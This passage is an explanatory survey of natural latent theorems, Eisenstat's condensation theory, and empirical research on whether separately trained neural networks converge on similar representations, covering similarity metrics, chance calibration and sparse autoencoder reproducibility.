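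Approximation is harder for continuous quantities. The sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, considers two measurements that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Unless the correlation is perfect, they have no informative exact natural latent. Any variable that mediates completely between them leaves a remainder, which is the information the second measurement would add about that variable once an observer has seen the first. When the errors are split evenly between the two measurements, the smallest possible remainder is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits.

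This remainder grows toward half a bit as the correlation between the measurements approaches 1, but it is zero when the measurements are identical. An observer can reduce the remainder by accepting some mediation error, but the larger of the two errors can't go below about 0.16 bits at a correlation of 0.8, or about 0.21 bits near 1.

The half bit also appears with Carol's coin. The second batch doubles the data for estimating the bias, which halves the variance of the estimate. This adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. But the information the batches share grows by about half a bit each time their length doubles. With a million flips per batch it reaches almost nine bits, so a half-bit remainder matters less, and it matters even less with the huge number of molecules in a gas.

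The remainder measures a weaker kind of redundancy, in which one part must contain everything the other part reveals about the variable but need not determine the variable. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") gave the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up at the same temperatures that give the reader goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the temperature. A coarser variable, whether the temperature is one that fogs the mirror, works better here.

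Wentworth and Lorell tried to prove in 2025 that such a replacement is always available, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the proof. Lorell (2026) then proved it in *Redux: stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, with help from language models and the proof checker Lean. If a variable has weak errors that add up to ε, some function of the data has strict errors that add up to at most 1771ε. Readers soon lowered the constant to 96, and another result shows that it can't go below about 1.95. With the constant at 96, weak errors totaling 0.001 bits guarantee strict errors totaling less than 0.1 bits, but weak errors totaling half a bit only guarantee a total of at most 48 bits, which is far more than Carol's two batches have in common.

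### What the observers must already share

Alice's guarantee depends on three things that she and Bob must have in common from the start.

The theorem requires both observers to make the same predictions. Real observers agree only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem doesn't allow for errors in this condition. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample using a channel with a million random input bits and a million output bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2^(−50). For Alice, the million input bits are a natural latent, while for Bob the natural latent is empty. Both latents meet the required conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the two sets of predictions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler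 divergence, so about 50 bits of evidence could turn one observer's view into the other's.

Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is an extreme disagreement, since Alice and Bob each consider the other's theory less likely than one in a trillion. The example therefore shows that observers can have wildly different concepts when their divergence is small relative to the amount of data, but not when their views are nearly identical. One reader also doubted that natural latents should be stable here, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers think about a whole brain.

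*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* proves a related theorem that can be used as a check. Suppose a modeler averages the predictions of several models and finds an approximate natural latent in the result. If the same variable stays natural when the modeler changes the weights, it is approximately natural under every one of the models. The post's example is a set of models for share prices, with "market conditions" as the latent variable. If one of the models returned random prices, market conditions would stop being a natural latent as that model's weight increased. This check resembles a sensitivity analysis of a prior, but here a theorem establishes what stability implies.

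The observers must also divide the data in the same way. Suppose Carol flips one coin all Monday and an unrelated coin all Tuesday. If X₁ is Monday's flips and X₂ is Tuesday's, the parts share no information. If X₁ is every odd-numbered flip and X₂ is every even-numbered one, they share the biases of both coins. The number of parts matters too, because Wentworth and Lorell's error bound gets worse with more parts. They therefore suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

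Robert Adragna objected that any dataset contains a massive number of natural latents. A collection of dogs shares the latent variable "dog", but the grey dogs with three legs share more than that, and so does every other subset. The theorem shows that two observers who consider the same subset will find the same variable, but it doesn't determine which subsets they will consider. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a more general theorem about whole sets of concepts. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* compares the two theories.

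Finally, Bob's latent variable must explain the entire connection between the parts. People can often make good predictions without such an explanation. For example, a doctor may know that two symptoms tend to occur together without having a diagnosis that explains why. The doctor can predict one symptom from the other as well as a specialist can, but has no variable from which to infer the specialist's diagnosis.

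Even when all three conditions hold, they guarantee only that Bob's variable determines Alice's. If Bob's variable is a list of a trillion trillion molecules, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never work out the temperature or have any use for it.

### A goal as a latent variable

A made-up example suggests how Wentworth and Lorell's theorem could apply to goals, though they don't apply it that way themselves. Suppose half of all mice seek cheese, half seek light, and each reaches its target 80% of the time. In every trial, the experimenter puts the cheese on one side and a lamp on the other. Each mouse runs ten trials in the morning and ten in the afternoon.

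Once an observer knows a mouse's goal, the morning runs give no further information about the afternoon runs, so the goal mediates between them. The goal is also nearly redundant, because either set of ten runs reduces an observer's average uncertainty about it from one bit to 0.065 bits. Anyone else who makes the same predictions and has a variable that fully mediates between the two sets could therefore work out the goal from that variable to within 0.13 bits, even if they have never thought of mice as wanting anything.

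The example stops working if its details change slightly. If some mice are more accurate than others, those that do well in the morning will tend to do well in the afternoon, and the goal no longer explains the whole connection between the two halves. The natural latent would also have to include accuracy, which ten trials measure only roughly. If each mouse picks a new goal at random at lunchtime, the two halves have nothing in common. If every mouse seeks cheese, the goal never varies, so it carries no information between the halves. The choice of population therefore affects the answer, much as a prior does.

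Another difficulty with the triangle in the gridworld is that the two halves of its path share a position as well as a goal, because the second half starts where the first ends. Wentworth and Lorell discuss systems in which part of the state lasts and information about the rest is soon lost, and they expect the lasting part to be a natural latent between two distant times. An experimenter could therefore leave a long gap between the halves, so that a permanent goal would still affect the second half but the triangle's position at the start of the gap would not.

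None of this shows whether the shared variable is a goal. If one observer sorts the mice by goals and another by rules such as "turn towards the smell", and both predict the same runs, their variables are identical except for the labels. The theorem guarantees that they will sort the mice into the same groups, but they can still disagree about whether the mice in either group are agents.

### From the theorem to the natural abstraction hypothesis

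The theorem is part of a larger project on Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the world itself favours certain high-level concepts, so that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell note that a baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is far too little information to single out one meaning from all the conceivable ones. The baby must already have narrowed down the candidates in much the same way as the adults who use the word. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations.

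One possible explanation is that a mind with limited capacity has a reason to use a natural latent when predicting one part of the world from another, because the latent is the smallest variable that mediates between them. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a mind that can't rely on any single observation. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuition about what minds will tend to do, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

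Wentworth describes the approach as "territory-first" in *The Plan* (2025). On this view, the gas itself mostly determines which variables an observer needs. Its chaotic motion soon erases all usable information about its earlier state except a few quantities, such as its energy and volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to use those quantities to predict the gas, however differently their minds worked.

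This argument is persuasive for the gas. The laws of motion destroy no information, so an observer who knew every molecule's position exactly could predict more than the temperature allows, but the precision required grows so fast that no physical observer could maintain it for long. A more serious qualification is that the result depends on scale. Over very short times, sound waves also connect the two regions, and over very long times the box itself cools and leaks. Temperature is a natural latent for the distances and times in between, which somebody has to choose.

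The main objection is that the theorem applies only if a natural latent exists, and it doesn't establish how often one does. A gas at equilibrium is an unusually favourable case because it has vast numbers of similar parts and its dynamics erase almost all information outside the latent. Nobody has shown that dogs, cities or goals are similar in these respects. The theorem also assumes that the observers predict the same data. People share senses and instruments that work at a human scale, so their agreement about dogs might reflect what they can observe as much as how the world is divided up. An observer that perceived only chemical traces, or only changes over centuries, would have different data, so the theorem would not apply to its concepts.

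Wentworth plans to make progress by studying many ordinary physical systems and checking how well the mathematics applies to them. For the mice, that would mean measuring both errors. Someone who claims that a goal is a natural latent should be able to say which two parts of the record reveal it, how precisely each does, and how much of the connection between them it leaves unexplained.

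## Condensation: when two observers must share a set of concepts

The natural latent theorem compares one of Alice's latent variables with one of Bob's, but most observers have many latents, and these overlap. Someone might explain a year of records on laboratory mice by each mouse's goal, the litter it came from and the daily room temperature. These bear on different parts of the records. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) examines when two observers' whole collections of latents must correspond.

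### Filing information under the questions it answers

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares the theory to an information desk. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. A notebook on differential equations should carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Otherwise the notebooks on those two subjects would each repeat the material, and the clerk would fetch it twice for a visitor who asked about both. Ordinary compression would squeeze the whole library into one block. *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski's sequel, uses the term "local relevance" for the property that compression loses, that a typical question needs only a small part of the information.

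In the formal version, the observations are variables X₁, X₂ and so on, and both observers agree on their joint distribution. A *latent variable model* labels each latent with the set of observations it contributes to, so Y_A contributes to the observations in A. Most of these latents can be empty. The only requirement is that the latents contributing to an observation together determine it.

The *conditioned score* is the amount of information an observer has to read to answer a question about a set of observations Q:

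χ(Q) = Σ H(Y_B | latents above Y_B)

The sum runs over every label B that shares at least one observation with Q. The latents above Y_B are those whose labels contain B and something more. An observer who reads Y_B always reads these too, so Y_B contributes only the information it adds to them. The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the entropy of the observations in Q, because the latents determine those observations.

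### A good and a bad organisation

Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits are read under four ways of storing them. Three are Kirchner's, and the second is added here.

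| Question | Floor | Each word separately | Everything in one latent | Topic under words 2 and 3 | Topic under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Storing each word separately repeats the topic, while storing all the words in a single latent makes the observer read words it doesn't need. If the topic is stored only under words 2 and 3, the latent for word 1 must also contain it, so the observer reads the topic twice for exactly those questions that combine word 1 with another word.

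Kirchner also computed the score for concepts extracted from small language models, including GPT-2 small. On openings of children's stories, sparse autoencoders scored better than principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a network's activity varies most. Random directions, the negative control, scored worst. But principal component analysis scored better when the shared information was which of 50 words had come first. With only four yes-or-no concepts available, the autoencoder used each one to detect a single word, while principal component analysis split the 50 words into large groups, which conveys more information.

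In three further settings, including random passages from the web, Kirchner expected no method to find anything, and every method came within about 0.1 bits of filing each word separately. This result depends on using word positions as the observations, so Kirchner doesn't conclude that such text has no shared concepts. Kirchner also didn't test the theory's central claim, that two well-scoring organisations agree with each other.

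The score also depends on how visitors ask questions. Demski finds the retrieval rule artificial, and points out that if only retrieval counted and visitors asked one question at a time, the most efficient library would have a separate notebook for each answer and no shared concepts. A reader of the review also found that invariance fails when an observation that never varies is added. The addition carries no information, but Eisenstat's definition doesn't count the old and new sets of observations as equivalent, because it requires them to have the same number of members.

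Another difficulty arises when the latents are pieces of a computer program. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Jeremy Gillen considers a picture of two red squares, which should have one string for the idea of a red square and another for each particular square. This approach works well for the squares but not for a random list in which 70% of the bits are ones. Each bit in the list carries only 0.88 bits of information, but a string that records it must be at least one bit long, so recording the 70% does not shorten the description. Gillen describes an approach of Eisenstat's that should help, in which the top string assigns probabilities to the other strings and each of those is measured by the negative logarithm of its probability instead of its length.

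### Perfect condensation

A condensation is *perfect* if its conditioned score equals the floor for every question. The excess over the floor is the sum of two parts, neither of which can be negative:

χ(Q) − H(X_Q) = dependence missing from the hierarchy + H(latents read | X_Q)

The first part is zero if each latent is independent of all the others except those below it, given the latents above it. The second part is zero if the observations in Q determine every latent that the observer reads. Since Q can be a single observation, each observation must by itself determine all the latents that contribute to it. In Kirchner's example, any one word reveals the topic.

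Noisy data can't meet this condition. In the earlier example, half the mice seek cheese and half seek light, and each reaches its target 80% of the time. If the observer files the goal under all ten trials, answering a question about one trial takes 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 bits, although the minimum is 1. Answering a question about all ten takes 8.22 bits, close to the minimum of 8.15, because ten trials are nearly always enough to identify the goal. Without the goal, the same question would take 10 bits.

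Some data have no good condensation. Suppose the cheese is on a random side, the mouse moves at random, and the record shows the cheese's side, the mouse's move and whether it ate. Any two of these determine the third, but one alone gives no information about either of the others. The whole record contains two bits. Filing the three separately means reading three bits to answer a question about all of them, when two would be enough, and filing them together means reading two bits to answer a question about one, when one would be enough. Every other arrangement also requires reading extra bits for some question. Demski notes that a perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately.

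### What two perfect condensations share

If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observations, their latents correspond in groups. For any set A, Alice's latents whose labels contain A (including A itself) together determine Bob's latents with those labels, and vice versa. If Y denotes Alice's latents, Z denotes Bob's, and ⊇A denotes the labels that contain A, then Y_⊇A and Z_⊇A are functions of each other.

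The argument for a set of two observations, X₁ and X₂, extends the one for natural latents.

1. Each observation determines every one of Alice's latents that contribute to it, so X₁ alone determines her group for the pair, and so does X₂.
2. Bob's latents for X₁ determine X₁, so they also determine Alice's group. The same is true of his latents for X₂.
3. Once the latents that contribute to both observations are known, Bob's latents for X₁ are independent of his latents for X₂. Two independent sets can both determine Alice's group only if it no longer varies, so the latents that contribute to both must already determine it.

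Swapping Alice and Bob proves the reverse. For larger sets, the third step is repeated with one more observation each time.

The correspondence holds for groups of latents because individual latents can look completely unrelated. Suppose both observers file the topic under all three words. For the first word, Alice's latent records whether it is alphabetically first or second within its topic, which puts "cat" with "hammer" and "dog" with "saw". Bob's latent puts "cat" with "saw" and "dog" with "hammer". Both condensations are perfect, yet the mutual information between these two latents is zero. Given the topic, each latent determines the other, but a check that compared latents one at a time would miss this agreement.

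Demski reports that Eisenstat wanted to explain how different agents can share concepts without assuming that there is one correct way to represent the world. But where a perfect condensation exists, its groups are mathematically the only ones possible, apart from relabelling.

The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this correspondence. Alice can file a natural latent under all the observations and each observation under its own label, which gives a perfect condensation. Nothing lies above the top latent, so the correspondence implies that Alice's top latent and Bob's determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell proved this directly. If the mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, the conditioned score exceeds its floor by at most 2ε.

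An observer can also derive natural latents from a condensation. For any set of observations, the collection of all latents that contribute to at least two of them approximately mediates between the observations, and an observer can approximately recover it from all but one of them. A natural latent must be recoverable from a single observation, which is possible here when nearly all the information the observations share is in latents that contribute to every one of them. So one condensation can supply natural latents for many subsets. This partly answers Adragna's worry that any dataset contains a massive number of them, because Alice and Bob no longer have to pick the same subset. They still have to start from the same observations.

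### Information in neighbouring concepts

Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* covers imperfect condensations. Let R be one or more of Alice's latents. Choose some groups of observations, B₁ to Bₙ, and keep only those of Bob's latents that contribute to at least one observation in every group. Then

H(R | Bob's kept latents) ≤ H(R | X_B₁) + … + H(R | X_Bₙ) + mediation errors

The left side measures how uncertain someone who knows Bob's kept latents would be about Alice's. Each entropy on the right measures how uncertain R remains given one group of observations. The mediation errors measure the information that sets of Bob's latents still carry about each other once their shared latents are known. When there are only two observations and each is its own group, this is the same bound as for natural latents.

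The choice of groups involves a trade-off. Suppose a mouse runs 100 trials, the last five of them in a different room. Alice has a latent for the mouse's goal. Bob has one latent that contributes to all 100 trials and another, the temperature of the first room, that contributes only to the first 95. To show that Bob's general latent contains the goal by itself, one group must omit the first 95 trials. But the other five, if each indicates the goal with 80% accuracy, leave 0.24 bits of uncertainty about it. Even if every other error is negligible, the theorem therefore allows Bob's temperature latent to hold up to 0.24 bits of information about the goal.

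If the two groups are instead the first 50 trials and the last 50, the goal can be inferred almost perfectly from either group, and the bound is close to zero. But the temperature latent contributes to both groups, so we can conclude only that Bob's two latents together determine the goal. When information leaks between neighbouring concepts like this, the theorem can still give a tight bound for a larger set of latents, but individual concepts match less exactly.

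### Almost perfect condensation

Eisenstat has since worked on conditions that realistic data could meet and that still imply useful agreement. One of these, *almost perfect condensation*, has three parts:

- the observer uses at most a fixed number of latents
- any sufficiently large sample of the observations that a latent contributes to determines that latent to within ε bits
- if two sets of latents each include everything above their members, they carry at most ε bits about each other once the latents they have in common are known

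For example, suppose there are many dice with different biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. One sum reveals little about either die, so no perfect condensation stores the biases. But if each die contributes to many sums, those sums together reveal its bias. The construction also requires that no two dice contribute to nearly the same set of sums, because their effects would then be hard to tell apart.

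The latents are *well-separated* if the labels of any two differ by more observations than it takes to recover a latent. How closely the two observers' concepts match depends on this property. Eisenstat describes three results informally, without full proofs:

| Almost perfect condensations | How the latents correspond |
|---|---|
| Both well-separated | one to one |
| Only Alice's well-separated | each of Alice's to a set of Bob's, with no overlap between the sets |
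| Neither well-separated | each latent depends on a small set of the other observer's |

Well-separatedness is hard to achieve when concepts come in many sizes. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the whole tree and another a single branch. The two are well-separated only if an observer can recover the tree's overall shape from the observations outside the branch. This is easy if the branch is a twig, but an observer who saw nothing of a large limb would have a poor idea of the tree's shape, so the latents for the tree and the limb are not well-separated.

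The number of observations can also be misleading, because a hundred colour samples from one corner of the picture reveal less about the tree than a hundred scattered across the picture. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a condition on how well the sample covers the region, though it isn't clear which real scenes would satisfy even this condition.

### A random walk with no matching concepts

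Suppose a walker starts at zero and takes 1,000 steps, each up or down one unit with equal probability, and the observations are the walker's positions. Alice cuts the walk at step 500 and uses the position there as her top latent. She then cuts each half, at steps 250 and 750, and continues until the pieces are single steps. Bob does the same but cuts first at step 400, then at 200 and 600. Given the position at a cut, the positions before it are independent of the positions after it, so both hierarchies meet the third condition exactly.

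Yet Alice's top latent has no counterpart near the top of Bob's hierarchy. The figures below, calculated for these cuts, show how well someone could infer the position at step 500 from other positions. The last two rows apply if Bob cuts at those steps further down his hierarchy.

| Positions known | Typical error at step 500 | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None but the start | 22 | 5.5 |
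| Step 400 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Steps 400 and 600 | 7 | 3.9 |
| Steps 490 and 510 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Steps 499 and 501 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Two of Bob's latents are enough to locate Alice's to within about two units if they come from far enough down the hierarchy. Eisenstat describes the general relation as few-to-one: a small number of one observer's variables approximately determine each of the other's, and the precision depends on how fine a level they come from. It is an open question whether something similar holds for a magnet near its critical temperature. Such a magnet has regions within regions at every scale, and physicists already describe it with several schemes of coarse-grained variables.

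To compare Alice's and Bob's concepts, we can measure how many of Bob's latents it takes to determine each of Alice's, and how many bits of uncertainty remain. This is more informative than looking only for matching pairs, which would show disagreement about the walk, or allowing any number of Bob's latents, which would always show agreement because all of them together determine every position. For a mouse, we might find that one observer's "wants cheese" matches no single variable of another observer's, but follows almost exactly from two of them, such as how hungry the mouse is and which smells it has learned to follow.

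## Whether trained neural networks converge on the same representations

The theorems about natural latents and condensation describe idealised observers, but researchers can also study real ones by recording the internal activity of trained neural networks. Given a photograph, each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called a *representation* of the photograph. The numbers work like coordinates, so inputs the network treats as similar lie close together. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, separately trained networks should arrange the same inputs in much the same way.

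### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from shadows on a wall. The shadows correspond to the images and text on which the networks are trained.

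Huh and colleagues expect convergence for three reasons. Few representations work well for many tasks, so each extra task leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the options further. Huh and colleagues prove that, in an idealised world, certain networks converge if they learn how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict. The proof assumes that every sensor records events without losing information, so that images and text contain the same statistics.

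Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 standard vision tasks had representations more similar to one another. They then took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared how vision models arranged the images with how language models arranged the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement resembled a vision model's. The similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

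### Two ways to score similarity

Two networks can have different numbers of coordinates, and there is no given correspondence between one network's coordinates and the other's, so the coordinates can't be compared directly. Similarity scores therefore compare how each network represents the relations between inputs.

The 0.16 is a measure of *nearest-neighbour overlap*, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its ten nearest in the other. A score of 0.16 means that the two lists have 1.6 neighbours in common on average. Random lists would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

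*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) builds a table for each of two networks showing how similar each pair of inputs is, and centres each table so that its average is zero. It then measures how closely the two tables match. A score of 1 means that they are identical apart from scale.

Suppose two networks place six words on a line. Network A puts "cat" and "dog" at 0 and 1, "hammer" and "saw" at 10 and 11, and "car" and "bus" at 20 and 21. Network B swaps the animals with the tools and leaves the vehicles where they are. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 1, but CKA is 0.25. With larger groups, if network B keeps the groups in place but shuffles the words within each group, CKA stays close to 1 while the overlap drops.

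Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They switched to neighbour overlap, reasoning that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That reason is sensible, but they chose the score after seeing that CKA gave a weaker result, so the trend needed an independent check.

### Calibrating against chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. First, CKA between unrelated representations is above zero, and it rises with the number of coordinates relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match is more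 likely to be high by chance.

Their remedy is to shuffle the captions among the images, repeat the whole calculation including the search for the best layers, and do this many times. The threshold τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. To see how this can remove a trend, suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, while a large one has 0.60 and 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the large model's advantage disappears.

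Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image-caption pairs as in the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The networks' representations increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not necessarily on a shared global arrangement.

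The calibration may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of CKA differs between layers. When the calculation searches all the layers, the threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the ones that match best. In the example, if the large model's best-matching layers had a threshold of only 0.35, its calibrated score would be 0.38 and the advantage would return. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend with model size kept its sign after calibration. The evidence for global convergence is therefore weaker than it first looked, but nobody has ruled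 it out.

Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for global agreement without relying on exact distances. The paper linked all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the smallest total link length, and counted the links that two models' trees share. This count rose with model capability even after calibration, but the trend flattened as the paper required closer agreement on link lengths. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared between vision and language models, so the tree mostly repeats the local result. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but no trend with model size has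 been established for them.

### What counts as a neighbour

In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far larger sets. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small set, both models may match a photograph of a car with whatever other car is there. In a large set, the vision model can match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both are good matches.

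Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the change of scale. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000, so the ten nearest neighbours in the larger set form a much tighter group. When Koepke and colleagues kept the share at 1%, the overlap stayed stable. But at the finer scale, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept far more of their agreement than vision-language pairs did, so the networks represent fine detail consistently within each kind of input, but vision and language models organise it differently.

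Even with longer captions, vision and language models agreed less with each other than vision models did. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raised agreement, and suggested that captions might limit it by leaving out information. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of images, and agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of its level between vision models. For a score that compares the ranking of all the distances, the figure was 51% to 58%.

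They also tested whether the trend had continued, using 55 language models, some much newer. Among models that scored higher on reasoning or knowledge tests than the original study's strongest model, further gains on those tests did not bring the predicted rise in similarity to vision models. The trend partly continued when they ranked models by tests closer to predicting text. Whether more capable models align better therefore depends on the measures of both capability and alignment.

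### Same data, different random seeds

Vision and language models differ in almost everything, so a simpler test is to hold the data and architecture fixed and change only the random numbers that training starts from. The representations might still differ, because networks with the same output can have different distances between inputs. For example, doubling one coordinate of a network's representation and halving the weight that multiplies it leaves the output unchanged. But if three inputs lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), doubling the first coordinate changes the first input's nearest neighbour from the second input to the third.

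Shi and colleagues analyse this freedom in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Under idealised training, part of the arrangement depends on the starting weights. No amount of extra data removes this dependence, but adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, does. Several of their predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the assumptions, so their analysis explains how such differences can arise but not how large they are in practice.

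Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a stricter test on sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary items they call features. They trained several autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the seed. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They did this twice, first comparing the directions that detect features and then the directions that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

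Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so they were not simply noise.

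Every autoencoder was describing the same network, so the differences between them show that the tool doesn't find a unique set of features. They don't show that networks fail to converge. Anyone who uses autoencoders to compare two networks needs to know how much the results vary on a single network.

Older autoencoder designs, which penalise the total activity of the features, also gave more consistent results than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2 with an older design and smaller dictionaries. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Luke Marks and colleagues had already improved TopK autoencoders by training two at once and forcing them to align. This makes the features more repeatable, but because the training enforces the agreement, it is no longer evidence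 that the network itself contains those features.

Similar performance doesn't show that networks have learned the same representations either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can function alike without reproducing the same features. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' earlier finding that nearly random dictionaries score almost as well as trained ones.

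Matching features one at a time may also understate the agreement. In the theory of condensation, two observers' individual latents can look unrelated even though groups of them determine each other. Paulo and Belrose found that letting several features share a partner made little difference to the result, but this still compares single features. A fuller test would measure how well a few features from one autoencoder jointly predict each feature in another.

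### A shared world or shared data

Two networks that agreed perfectly might have found structure in the world, or they might have learned the same human habits. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people decide what to photograph and write about. Much of the training text and many of the training images come from the same internet. The networks are also biased toward simple solutions. If these shared influences explain the agreement, networks converge on how people record the world at human scale, and networks trained on other kinds of data might converge on a different representation.

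Two trained networks could agree on a mistake. If most photographs of cows show grass, both networks might use grass to recognise cows and get a high similarity score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on correlation cannot establish what a representation stands for.

Defenders of convergence can reply that this is a problem with narrow data. Training on satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as photographs should reduce the influence of any one source's peculiarities and widen the agreement between networks. Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks supports this expectation. Sceptics answer that people also built the instruments that produce these data, and that a network trained on a broad collection may only learn several separate sets of concepts, as physicists use different theories at different scales.

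If shared training data cause the networks to agree, their agreement should fall as the overlap in that data falls. If the world causes it instead, networks that use different sensors on the same objects should still agree, and the better they predict those objects, the more they should agree.

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared representations of the same galaxies seen by different instruments. Models whose representations better predicted a galaxy's redshift, mass and rate of star formation had more neighbour overlap between visible and infrared images, while CKA showed no significant trend. But the same network processed both sets of images, and most of the networks had trained on ordinary photographs or text. Comparing images with spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength, is more informative because a separate network that had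 never seen an image processed the spectra. The overlap again rose with the image model's predictive ability (p = 0.009), which is fairly good evidence that shared training photographs don't fully explain the trend.

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested 36 models and found significant overlap somewhere in the network in all 139 comparisons. But this overlap did not make redshift predictions transfer between surveys. The researchers trained simple formulas to predict redshift from a model's representations of one survey's images, then applied them to the same model's representations of another survey's images. The formulas explained about half of the variation in redshift within a survey, but across surveys they all did worse than guessing the average redshift.

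That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reuse the formula, but the two representations could still contain the same information. A rule that predicts ice from Celsius readings fails on Fahrenheit readings, even though each can be converted to the other. One could test for shared information by fitting a translation between the surveys before applying the formula. Duraphe and colleagues found that a fitted translation between images and spectra made it easier to match an image to the spectrum of the same galaxy, but they didn't test whether physical predictions carried over.

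*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of text, others as the positions of its atoms. The representations of these two kinds of model were more alike than those of vision and language models are. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. These results support convergence outside photographs and everyday text. However, for the small molecules tested, the string and the positions describe nearly the same structure, so similar representations are easier to reach than with a photograph and a caption.

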